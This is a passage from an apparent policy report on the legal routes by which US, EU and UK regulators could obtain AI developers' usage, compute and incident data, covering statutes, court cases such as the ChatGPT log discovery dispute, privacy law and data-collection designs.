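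The FTC could use such a return for its own rule, for example on deceptive AI products. But the FRONTIER Act, like the 2024 reporting proposal, has the Commerce Department regulate frontier models. The FTC may not publish trade secrets or confidential business figures, and it shares companies' material with other agencies mainly for law enforcement. Commerce's economists would therefore get the FTC's report but not the individual records behind it. They could ask the FTC to run their calculations and publish the totals, if the FTC's leadership agreed to spend a year on work for another agency. The FTC has some interest of its own in how people use AI, since it has also sent study orders on advertising, safety and data handling to companies that offer AI companions.

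### The Commerce Department's survey power

The Defense Production Act lets the president require reports from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence, and the Commerce Department conducts these surveys. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have added the quarterly AI reports whose burden trade groups disputed to the existing survey rules. Companies would also have had to answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The questions would have covered current and planned training, the security of the training process, who held the model weights, and red-teaming results.

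Those are compute records and part of a deployment record. The proposal did not cover customers or prices, so an analyst could have learned from the data which models a threshold covers but not what a delay costs users.

The proposal had still not become a final rule in February 2026, according to FR Tracker, a site that follows federal rulemaking. Comments closed in October 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on his first day back in office. Another president could revive it, because the power comes from the Defense Production Act rather than the revoked order. However, Congress renews this part of the act for only a few years at a time, so an agency would have to check that the power was still in force. The Department of Commerce (2024) had expected to keep updating the proposal's technical thresholds, which would also have let it follow changes in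 how developers train models.

Reusing the answers is harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the reports by the need for AI that is reliable, resists cyberattacks and is hard for adversaries to misuse. That purpose covers an analysis of a rule on model theft but not one on chatbots' medical advice, and courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government can't publish its answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Without those answers, the public would see very little of the evidence for the rule.

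### Surveys, subpoenas and the missing mandate

The Census Bureau can require businesses to answer its economic census and some of its other surveys, although the statute sets the fine for refusing at only $500. It could ask a large sample of firms which AI models they use, what they pay and what they did when a model became unavailable. The answers would cover business customers that developers can't see because they buy through resellers. The bureau may use answers only for statistics, so a regulator could not look up one developer's reply. It also withholds totals that would reveal a single company. Five to ten frontier developers are therefore too few for most of its tables, and a survey of their customers would work much better.

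Subpoenas are stronger but narrower. A regulator normally issues one while investigating a possible violation, and a committee of Congress can issue one when preparing legislation. An agency that obtained incident logs in a fraud case might later use them for a rule, but records from one company under investigation are a poor sample. The agency also can't open a sham investigation to collect data for cost-benefit analysis.

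By contrast, a 2010 law explicitly allows the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to collect information from financial companies to monitor markets in support of its rulemaking. No agency has an equivalent power for AI. The FTC can obtain usage records but doesn't regulate frontier models as such, Commerce can obtain compute records for defence purposes, and no federal agency has a general duty to collect reports of AI incidents. Tam notes that bills in Congress would require audits and incident reports, but none has become law.

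### What the voluntary framework and the state laws deliver

The voluntary early-access framework of June 2026 is for cybersecurity evaluations, according to Tam. An analyst can use an evaluation to learn what a model can do and roughly when the developer finished it, which helps in estimating avoided harm. An evaluation doesn't show who uses the model, what it is worth to them or how much compute went into it. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer can also decline to answer questions.

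The state laws are compulsory, but they mostly produce documents. California requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. These are a few of the fields in a deployment record. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report a critical safety incident within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours. Auditors in Illinois will check whether developers followed their own safety documents.

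None of the three laws requires developers to report account-level usage or a breakdown of compute. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, so every covered developer has to know its total compute, but it doesn't have to send the calculation to the state.

| Source | Usage | Compute | Deployment and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 framework | No | No | Test results, before release |
| California | No | No | Release details, risk summaries, critical incidents |
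| New York | No | No | Safety documents, incidents from January 2027 |
| Illinois | No | No | Audit findings from 2028 |

California's emergency office will publish an anonymized summary of incidents each year from 2027, but it may contain too few cases to calculate an incident rate. Regulators could also lose state sources of data. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that a draft bill Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

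### Approval for questions to ten or more companies

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies, even if answering is voluntary. The agency first takes public comments for sixty days, then sends the form to OIRA, the part of the budget office that also reviews rules, which has up to sixty more days to decide. The full 120 days would take two thirds of the 180 that the FRONTIER Act allows for the first regulations. If an agency skips the process, companies can ignore its questions without penalty.

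These requirements apply when an agency questions ten or more companies, and the FTC's orders on AI partnerships went to five. But the budget office's regulations presume that an agency is asking ten or more whenever it writes to all or most of an industry, and the country has only five to ten frontier developers. An agency could try to rebut that presumption by showing that the industry has, say, only seven members. It can't do so for a duty in a general rule, which always counts as asking ten or more, even if only three companies qualify today. Separately incorporated subsidiaries also count as separate companies.

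The act covers identical questions, so an agency could avoid it by sending each developer different ones. The answers would then not be comparable, which defeats the purpose of a panel. The act also exempts an investigation of a particular company, but it does cover a study of an industry.

A one-off study of a few developers can therefore probably start quickly, but a quarterly return can't. OIRA's approval lasts at most three years. An administration that opposes regulating AI can block the data collection by refusing to approve the form, long before anyone has estimated a cost or a benefit.

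### Customers' messages and account details

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that carry or store communications may give to the government. Message content has the strongest protection, and in practice the government needs a warrant to get it. An agency with a suitable subpoena can get a short list of customer details, including name, address, length and type of service, session times and means of payment. To get other customer details, it needs the customer's consent or a court order, which courts grant only for criminal investigations.

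The list would cover the plan, the product and the number of sessions in the usage extract described earlier, but probably not tokens, task categories or refusals. A company can't volunteer those either, because the act bars giving customer records to a government body unless one of its listed grounds applies. Companies may, however, give the same records to a private researcher, such as a university.

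Whether the act covers chatbots is unsettled. Congress wrote it for services that pass messages between people or that store and process data for customers. Chatbots fit the first description poorly and the second somewhat better. But the act protects stored content only if the provider is barred from using it for anything other than storage and processing, and many developers train models on consumers' chats. Business customers may have more protection than consumers because their contracts usually forbid training on their chats.

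Before a court settles this, an agency can ask each developer to calculate the results itself and send only totals for groups of accounts. It can also rely on consent. When New York City demanded records from home-rental platforms, its ordinance required the platforms to obtain consent from every host. Removing names and replacing account numbers with random codes helps but may not be enough, because a row about one customer could still count as information about that customer.

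Once the agency has the file, a different law applies, the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies but, as Ramzanali and Lenhart point out, not industry. If officials look up records by a person's name or identifying number, the agency has to publish a notice describing the file and limit who it shares the records with. A usage panel probably falls outside the act if it replaces names with random codes that only the developer can decode.

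### Bulk demands and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and companies can invoke it against a demand for records, but courts have usually been lenient with agencies. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about reports to the FTC, the Supreme Court allowed demands that are within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and reasonably relevant. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that customers have no constitutional privacy interest in the records their bank keeps about them. Congress responded two years later by passing a law that limits federal agencies' access to bank records.

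More recent cases give companies and customers better arguments. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records, even though the phone company held them, because such records reveal so much about a person's life.

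*Airbnb v. City of New York* is the case closest to a bulk demand for usage records. To help the city find illegal hotels, a 2018 ordinance required rental platforms to send it a monthly file on every listing, with the host's name and address, the nights rented and the money received. In January 2019, federal judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the ordinance before it took effect. He found that the platforms had their own privacy interest in the data, partly because secrecy kept it from competitors, and that the city was demanding data on every listing with no end date and no link to suspected violations. The city settled in 2020 for a narrower law that requires quarterly reports and leaves out homes let for only a few nights and many small lettings.

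That ruling came from one trial judge at an early stage, and the city was gathering evidence against hosts. An agency that only wants to estimate the cost of a delay isn't trying to catch anyone, but the breadth of its demand would still trouble a court. The agency might ask for a weekly row on all 100 million accounts indefinitely, or on a random 0.1 percent of them for the thirteen weeks around a change in safeguards. The smaller request would give an analyst nearly everything they need, and a judge would find it much easier to call reasonable.

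*Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022) is more favorable to agencies. Los Angeles made scooter-rental companies send it the location of every scooter, without riders' names, and a federal appeals court rejected a rider's challenge. The court reasoned that riders knew the companies collected these locations, and that the data didn't link a rider's trips to one another. A panel of AI accounts is useful because it links each customer's usage from week to week, so it somewhat resembles the phone records in *Carpenter*, though a weekly token count reveals far less than a map of someone's movements. No court has decided a case about such a panel, but the litigation over the Consolidated Audit Trail raises a similar question about share trading.

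Companies could also object that a reporting duty forces them to speak, but this objection is weaker when an agency asks for facts and keeps them confidential. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because the reports forced the companies to take positions on disputed subjects. A demand for the number of biology requests a model refused would be easier to defend than a demand that the developer explain why biology is dangerous.

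### Trade secrets and promises of confidentiality

Developers will say, often correctly, that compute budgets and customer spending are trade secrets. That rarely stops an agency from collecting them, but it does limit the agency's freedom to release them. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who releases a company's secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and loses their job. The act covers a company's income, costs and losses as well as its technical methods, so it would apply to most of a compute record.

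The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records but exempts confidential business information. Until 2019, courts generally applied the exemption only with proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, where a newspaper wanted to know how much shops took in from food stamps, the Supreme Court held that information qualifies if its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer's monthly token count would easily qualify, but a revenue figure already published in a stock-market filing would not.

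In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing test data submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. The company had no such claim for data it submitted when there was no guarantee. An AI agency should therefore say on the form which totals it will publish. Otherwise it may later have to choose between breaking a promise to the companies and failing its duty to disclose the data behind a rule.

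Statistical agencies promise the strictest confidentiality. Under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, an employee who knowingly discloses an identifiable answer can get up to five years in prison. The agency may use the answers to describe groups, but not for any decision that affects a particular company. It could therefore estimate the total cost of a thirty-day delay, but not check whether one developer crossed a FLOP threshold. This restriction is probably acceptable to a cost-benefit analyst, because companies have less reason to distort their answers when nobody can use them for enforcement. But the agency would have to collect compute records twice if it wanted to enforce a threshold as well as study one.

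Agencies can share the information they collect unless another law forbids it, and staff who receive a confidential file face the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as the staff who sent it. The FTC's limits and the statistical laws both restrict sharing, so Commerce could obtain much less from other agencies than the general rule suggests.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A copyright lawsuit shows how much customer data an American court will make an AI company hand over. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers followed. To learn how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, the publishers asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, and they accepted (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to search for the publishers' work and hand over only matching conversations.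 OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99 percent of the sample had nothing to do with the publishers' claims.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Wang reasoned that conversations without any copied text still bear on OpenAI's fair-use defence, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' work. An economist would want those conversations too, because the share of conversations that contain copied text can't be calculated from the matches alone.

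Stein accepted that users have sincere privacy interests but found three safeguards sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the parties may do with the material. He distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls because users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out business, education and API customers. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* adds that access controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats, and that Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations in another case.

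Getting usable data took much longer than winning the order. The publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), gave their account in a July motion for sanctions. OpenAI first delivered the chats in December 2025, after a software tool had made 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable." A version with fewer redactions arrived on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

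The publishers also say that OpenAI replaced about 10 percent of the conversations they had selected, after deleting some and losing others to a processing error. The motion's detailed figures, a little over a million deleted and 731,402 lost, add up to closer to 9 percent. The publishers accuse OpenAI of hiding its ability to search its logs, and of having already removed identifying details from 78 million other conversations by June 2023. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against copied text.

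OpenAI's spokesman called the accusations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of invading the privacy of people uninvolved in the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that the company told the court in August that it had neither broken the order to preserve its logs nor misrepresented its ability to search them. The sanctions motion appears to still be pending.

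The dispute offers rare evidence of what such a demand costs. An OpenAI engineer estimated that removing identifying details from 20 million conversations would take one person three to four working days, spread over three to four weeks. Computing costs would be extra, but they are redacted in the public version of the motion. The publishers count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings in their wider dispute over evidence. An agency should expect most of the expense to come from legal work rather than engineering.

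OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample of 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 per million, and chance alone would allow a true rate between about 0.8 and 1.8. The replaced chats add some doubt, but if all 24 came from the 18 million original conversations, and the 2 million missing ones had contained copied text ten times as often, the rate would still be tiny, at about 2.5 per million. The publishers' stronger objection is that the count covers only word-for-word copying, while the deletions removed a disproportionate share of the chats in which ChatGPT looked up articles on the web. If they are right, a larger sample drawn from the same logs would have the same bias.

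An agency planning a usage study should therefore fix the sample and the redaction rules in writing before the company starts work, have the company preserve the selected records at once, and test a few thousand rows before accepting millions. Preserving records can itself harm privacy. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to erase, and OpenAI publicly fought the order until it could restore users' control. Preserving a sample of token counts would cause far less trouble than preserving everyone's messages.

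However, the ruling is not a precedent for an agency's demand, because Stein was applying the rules for evidence in a civil lawsuit, where the publishers had a claim to prove and a judge was supervising both sides. He did not decide what the Fourth Amendment allows a government to collect in bulk, and the publishers are not a government body under the Stored Communications Act. Both sides have now asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, and on 6 November he accepted 56 outside briefs, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. An agency could cite his earlier order as evidence that a company can release millions of records under workable safeguards, but it would still need a statute that authorizes it to demand them.

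## What European Union and United Kingdom law allows a regulator to demand

The European Union's AI Act makes developers record how much compute they used to train a model, and lets the European Commission demand the record. Neither the United States nor the UK has an equivalent law, although the UK's statistics office can require data from larger businesses. Lawmakers created these powers to enforce rules and produce statistics, so they cover only part of what a cost-benefit analysis needs.

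### What the AI Act makes developers write down

The act's documentation duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, including any frontier developer selling in the EU. A provider must keep a technical file on each model and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, on request. Orrick (2024) summarises the file and the related safety papers as covering technical documentation, capabilities and risk assessments. An annex to the act lists the file's contents, and several items match fields in the compute and deployment records described earlier.

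| Item in the file | What an analyst could learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and training time | Which models a threshold covers | Compute for unrelated experiments, internal use and serving customers |
| Energy consumption | A rough check on the compute figure | Any use of energy after training |
| Release date and methods of distribution | When people could start using the model, and whether they could download it | How many people use it |
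| Intended tasks and acceptable uses | Which services a rule might affect | What customers really do with it |
| Test results | What the model can do | How often it does harm |

The energy figure may be a poor check on the compute figure. A provider that doesn't know its energy use may estimate it from compute, so an error in the compute figure would carry over to the energy figure.

Developers of models that may pose systemic risk also have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which adds to the deployment record. For the thirty-day review in the earlier example, the Commission could use all this information to count the models the review would have covered and date their releases, but it still would not know whether a month's delay costs each account $2 or nothing.

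### The purposes of the Commission's powers

Until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could only engage with developers informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Since then the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, require the developer to change, restrict or withdraw it.

The first power, set out in the European Commission's *Article 91*, lets the Commission request the documentation described above or any additional information "that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". Suppose it asked OpenAI for a year of weekly usage by account, to estimate the cost of a new rule delaying releases. Those records aren't in the technical file, so they would be additional information. The request would almost certainly fall outside the power, because a company can't comply with a rule that doesn't exist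 yet.

It is less clear whether the Commission could request the technical file itself for reasons other than checking compliance. On one reading of the sentence it could, because the words about compliance limit only the additional information. But the Commission has to state the legal basis and purpose of every request, and the power is in a section on supervision and enforcement. Another article limits authorities to requesting data that are strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers. A cautious official would request the file to check compliance, which is a genuine reason to want it, and then ask the lawyers whether colleagues working on a new rule may use the figures.

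Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model to assess compliance, when the information already gathered isn't enough, or "to investigate systemic risks at Union level". The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Investigating systemic risks is the broader purpose, and it could help estimate a rule's benefits. For example, experts could measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack before and after its developer adds a safeguard, but they wouldn't learn what the safeguard costs legitimate customers.

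The act's scientific panel of independent experts may be a better way to get compute data. The panel can ask the Commission to request information it needs for its tasks, which include advising on which models pose systemic risk. That advice could cover whether to move the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the panel could probably justify asking for the compute figures of models near it.

The act also requires the Commission to review the law periodically, which is when a cost-benefit analysis would be most useful. Member states and national authorities have to supply information for those reviews, but developers don't. Officials can still ask developers for it, and the AI Office may open what the act calls a "structured dialogue" before making a formal request. A developer that wants a lighter rule might gladly talk about its costs, but it would have less reason to volunteer figures suggesting that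 those costs were small.

### What the simplification package changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It does not seem to have changed model providers' documentation duties, since none of the key changes listed by Addleshaw Goddard (2026) concerns them. The Commission's current text, which marks amended passages, shows none in the articles on information requests and evaluations.

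Two changes do affect cost-benefit analysis. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for many high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have moved to 2027 and 2028. Companies will start paying for the existing duties later, which changes the baseline for any new rule on those systems. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the AI Office also became the sole supervisor of AI systems built on their provider's own model. One office can now look at both a developer's model and the chatbot built on it, which should make it easier to match incidents to model versions.

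The Commission said the whole package, including its changes to privacy and cybersecurity law, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Its standard method for estimating such savings resembles the British and Californian ones and needs no usage, compute or deployment records. The estimate covers paperwork savings but not any harm that the postponed duties would have prevented.

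The package also includes changes to the Data Act, which were still going through the legislative process in July. The Act lets public bodies demand company data in cases of exceptional need. Outside emergencies, a body can demand only non-personal data that it needs for a task the law explicitly gives it, such as producing official statistics, and only after trying other ways to get the data. A statistics office could perhaps use this power to obtain token totals by industry. The Commission's proposal would end that possibility by limiting the power to emergencies.

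### Confidentiality and the duty to delete

Everyone who applies the AI Act has to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. As in the United States, this restricts what an agency can publish more than what it can collect. The Commission could publish a range for training compute in an impact assessment, for instance, but probably not each developer's figure.

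Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need them for the original purpose. This is a serious problem for a panel, because an economist who wants to compare incident rates in 2027 and 2032 needs the rows from both years, and an official who collected the 2027 rows to check compliance may have had to delete them by 2028. The Commission could calculate and store the totals it expects to need before it deletes the rows, but nobody can predict every question that a later rule will raise.

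### Whether a panel of accounts is personal data

Many AI accounts belong to individuals, so usage records also come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers information about any identifiable person and binds both the developer that sends the records and the authority that receives them.

The developer and the authority each need a lawful basis. A developer can rely on a legal obligation if a law compels it to send the records, and an authority can rely on a public task that the law gives it. A panel that no law provides for fits neither basis well. The GDPR also forbids using data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which the company collected them. It treats statistics and scientific research as compatible if there are safeguards, so a study of average losses from a delay probably qualifies, while a search of the same file for customers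 who wrote malware probably doesn't. The regulator may also collect only what its purpose requires, so it can't collect the hour of each session if weekly totals are enough.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, opened draft guidelines on scientific research for comment this spring, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. The EDPB's July draft on anonymous data matters more here because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data.

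Replacing names with random codes makes a panel pseudonymous, which isn't the same as anonymous. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a person is identifiable if someone can tell them apart from others and treat them differently, even without knowing their name, using means that are reasonably likely to be used. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another.

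The developer keeps the key that links the codes to customers. If the law gives an authority a way to obtain such information, the EDPB counts that as a means the authority is reasonably likely to use. A regulator with the power to demand the key would therefore hold personal data even if it never intended to ask for it. A contractual promise not to ask wouldn't be enough, because the draft doesn't treat contract terms as equivalent to a legal ban. A statute forbidding the regulator to seek the key might be enough, if the ban were effective in practice.

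A university might be in a better position than a regulator. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends patient records without names to a research institute. If the institute works independently, whether the records are anonymous depends on whether the institute itself could identify the patients. By the same reasoning, a panel might be personal data for a regulator but anonymous for a university. The university loses that advantage if it is only carrying out the regulator's instructions. The developer would still have to tell its customers who receives their data, because the data are personal when the developer collects them.

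The panel's contents are another obstacle. One of the EDPB's three tests for anonymity is that no individual has a unique combination of values, and everything known to relate to one person counts as a single record. An account's thirteen weekly rows therefore form one record. If a regulator takes 100,000 accounts and sorts each account's weekly token count into one of ten bands, there are 10^13 possible patterns over thirteen weeks, and nearly every regular user's pattern would be unique.

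If the regulator instead asks only for average use before, during and after a change, with each average reported in one of five bands, there are 125 possible patterns, or 800 accounts per pattern on average. Rare patterns could still contain only one account, so the developer would have to merge those. Extra fields quickly undo the gain, because adding three plans, 27 countries and 20 task categories raises the number of combinations to 202,500, about twice the number of accounts.

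A unique record isn't personal data if no one could realistically connect it to a person. But if even one customer remains identifiable, the whole file comes under the GDPR unless the regulator handles the identifiable rows separately. Task categories add to the risk because an account with many health questions may reveal an illness, and the GDPR allows the use of health data only under special exemptions.

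Totals are safer, but subtracting one published total from another can still expose a person or a company. For example, if a regulator published usage for a small country, and then for the same country without one tiny customer group, the difference would reveal that group's usage.

A regulator should therefore assume that an account-level panel is personal data. The regulator needs a law that provides for the collection, a short list of fields and an end date. It could also have the developer calculate the results and send only totals, but the developer needs a lawful basis for that calculation too.

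British law grew out of the same regulation and keeps its main principles, but the EDPB's guidelines don't bind the UK. The UK's data protection regulator recommends testing whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone from the data. This is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone but has no special knowledge or equipment. A panel of detailed weekly records could easily fail that test too, for instance if a user had posted about their own usage online.

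### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lets outside researchers apply for internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company has to provide the data if a regulator approves the application. The AI Act doesn't give researchers this right.

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The label is odd, but the DSA has no category for large AI services, and ChatGPT can search the web, according to a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, reported in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties (Net.hr, *Komisija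 ChatGPT-ju, Redditu i Robloxu odredila status*, 2026). Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) counts 28 designated services. Claude isn't among them, so nobody could use this route to compare OpenAI's customers with Anthropic's.

Only researchers at research organisations can apply for internal data, though they don't have to be based in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data properly secure, according to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025). Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU or how well a company's measures against those risks work. Research on the second subject could include a study of how a safeguard changed both harm and use, which is close to what a cost-benefit analyst needs. A regulator could fund such a study but could not apply for the data itself. The regulators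 that enforce the DSA may use the data they demand from a company only to check compliance with the DSA.

The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, usually Ireland, makes the decision. In 2025 the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then designated (*Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access*, 2025). Researchers can apply to it directly or through the regulator in their own country. It encourages those in the EU to use their own regulator because it expects so many applications (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*). OpenAI's European company is also in Dublin.

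Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* describes the steps between approval and access to the data: the regulator sends the company a reasoned request, the company can ask for changes or go to mediation, and the two sides then sign access agreements. A company that thinks the researcher isn't entitled to any data may have to appeal within a short deadline.

Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September they had not approved any, Bruns reports.

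Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one refusal in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team at two Dutch universities wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including reports of harmful posts and internal moderation guidelines. They applied on the day the portal opened, in October 2025, and the Irish regulator rejected the application in February for failing five of seven criteria. They hadn't proved that they were eligible researchers, because they sent documents in a language the Irish regulator doesn't accept. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to govern the case, but the Dutch regulator's opinion wasn't binding. They now advise researchers to prepare an application as a legal case and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

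The refusal came after nearly four months, before negotiations with TikTok could begin. Later applicants have more guidance and may do better, but a regulator drafting a rule couldn't count on an answer in time.

The data could still be worth requesting for slower work. A Commission official, Victor Alamercery, told a Paris meeting in November that internal data include what individual users saw and the results of companies' tests of their algorithms (Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*). The equivalent at an AI developer might be a test that gave a new safeguard to a random half of users, which is the comparison an analyst would most want. Companies must publish catalogues of their internal data, and the detailed rules on EUR-Lex also let researchers request data that a catalogue leaves out. Alamercery acknowledged that platforms supply the evidence about their own risks, so researchers have to check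 it against other sources, such as court documents.

### What the UK can ask for

British researchers have no working equivalent of the DSA's route. In September 2026, a taskforce set up by Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, concluded that they still face significant barriers to social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Access had shrunk because companies could withdraw it at will. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later, according to the report's lead author, Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. A 2025 law lets ministers create a compulsory route, but only for online safety research.

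The UK has also relied on firms' cooperation for evidence about AI and jobs. In 2026 firms were asked to share aggregated workforce data under a voluntary agreement. Such data could help establish a baseline for what might happen to jobs without a new rule. If each firm reported its headcount by occupation every quarter, an analyst could see whether firms that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff. A single total for all firms would show only the overall trend. Neither kind of data would include tokens, training compute or incidents, which most firms whose staff use AI couldn't supply anyway.

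Voluntary data can also mislead, because firms that have just replaced staff with software have an obvious reason not to share theirs. Suppose a fifth of firms take part and their employment grows by 2 percent, while employment at the rest falls by 3 percent. If the firms are of similar size, total employment has fallen by 2 percent, but the shared data show growth.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has long run compulsory business surveys, and a 2017 law also lets it require larger businesses to hand over data they already hold. Like the US Census Bureau, it could survey employers about the AI tools they use. It might also require a developer's British arm to report monthly sales by industry. Its power to demand records that a parent company keeps in California is less certain.

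The ONS seldom uses its powers in this way. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Better Statistics, Better Government* (2026), it relies largely on purchased data and ad hoc agreements. The institute proposes a unit to negotiate long-term access to company data, with compulsion as a fallback. Its best evidence comes from supermarket checkout records, which the ONS began using for some grocery prices in March 2026. With those records, measured inflation would have been at least 0.03 percentage points lower each year from 2019 to 2025. That error adds at least £78 million a year to the cost of pensions and benefits that rise with inflation, so the records can be valuable to a government even if it never examines individual shoppers' purchases.

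The institute also wants the ONS to track AI adoption permanently across firms, workers and public services, which would support the AI Economics Institute that the Chancellor has announced. This tracking could supply much of the evidence on how businesses use AI, but it would provide little on private use at home and none on how developers divide their compute or how often their models cause harm.

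Like its US counterparts, the ONS couldn't give an AI regulator an individual developer's figures to use in enforcement. But accredited researchers can analyse detailed ONS records in secure settings for approved projects and take out results that don't identify anyone. A regulator's economists could apply for that access to estimate what a delay would cost British businesses, provided the ONS had already collected the necessary data from those businesses.

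## Choosing how to collect the records

An agency with the legal power to obtain records still has to decide how to collect them. It can take a one-off sample from each developer, or require a standing feed, which continuously sends records to the agency's own database. It can also have developers run its queries on their own servers and send back only the results, or link company data to official surveys.

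| Design | What it can estimate | Cost | Privacy risk | Openness to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off sample | The effect of one past change on customers | Low | Moderate, for a limited time | Moderate: the company prepares the file |
| Standing feed | Many changes, including unexpected ones | High | High: a permanent target for thieves | Moderate: sudden gaps stand out, but companies learn which figures matter |
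| Questions on company servers | Anything the company records, if it accepts the question | Moderate, mostly staff time | Low | High, unless someone checks the data and the code |
| Linked surveys | Effects on customers' jobs, output and spending | Moderate, and slow | Moderate: the link adds detail about each firm | Low: the agency can compare two separate sources |

### One-off samples

The small request described earlier covers 0.1 percent of 100 million accounts over thirteen weeks. That comes to 1.3 million rows, which an ordinary laptop can handle. If those weeks surround a past release, neither the company nor its customers knew at the time that anyone would study the records, so they had no reason to act differently.

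The company could still leave out unfavorable accounts. To make this harder, the agency can have it finalize the complete list of account codes and submit a digital fingerprint of the list, a short string that would change if anyone altered it. The agency then draws a random sample from the list. To hide the customers a safeguard had hurt most, the company would have to remove all of them before the draw, and the agency should notice the missing payments when it compares the list with billing totals.

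A sample goes out of date when new models arrive, and it can't cover a past event if the company has deleted the records. Requiring companies to keep weekly rows for, say, three years would prevent that loss without making them send anything to the government. After an unexpected event, such as the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models, the agency could request a sample that included the weeks before it.

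### What a standing feed cost in the US share market

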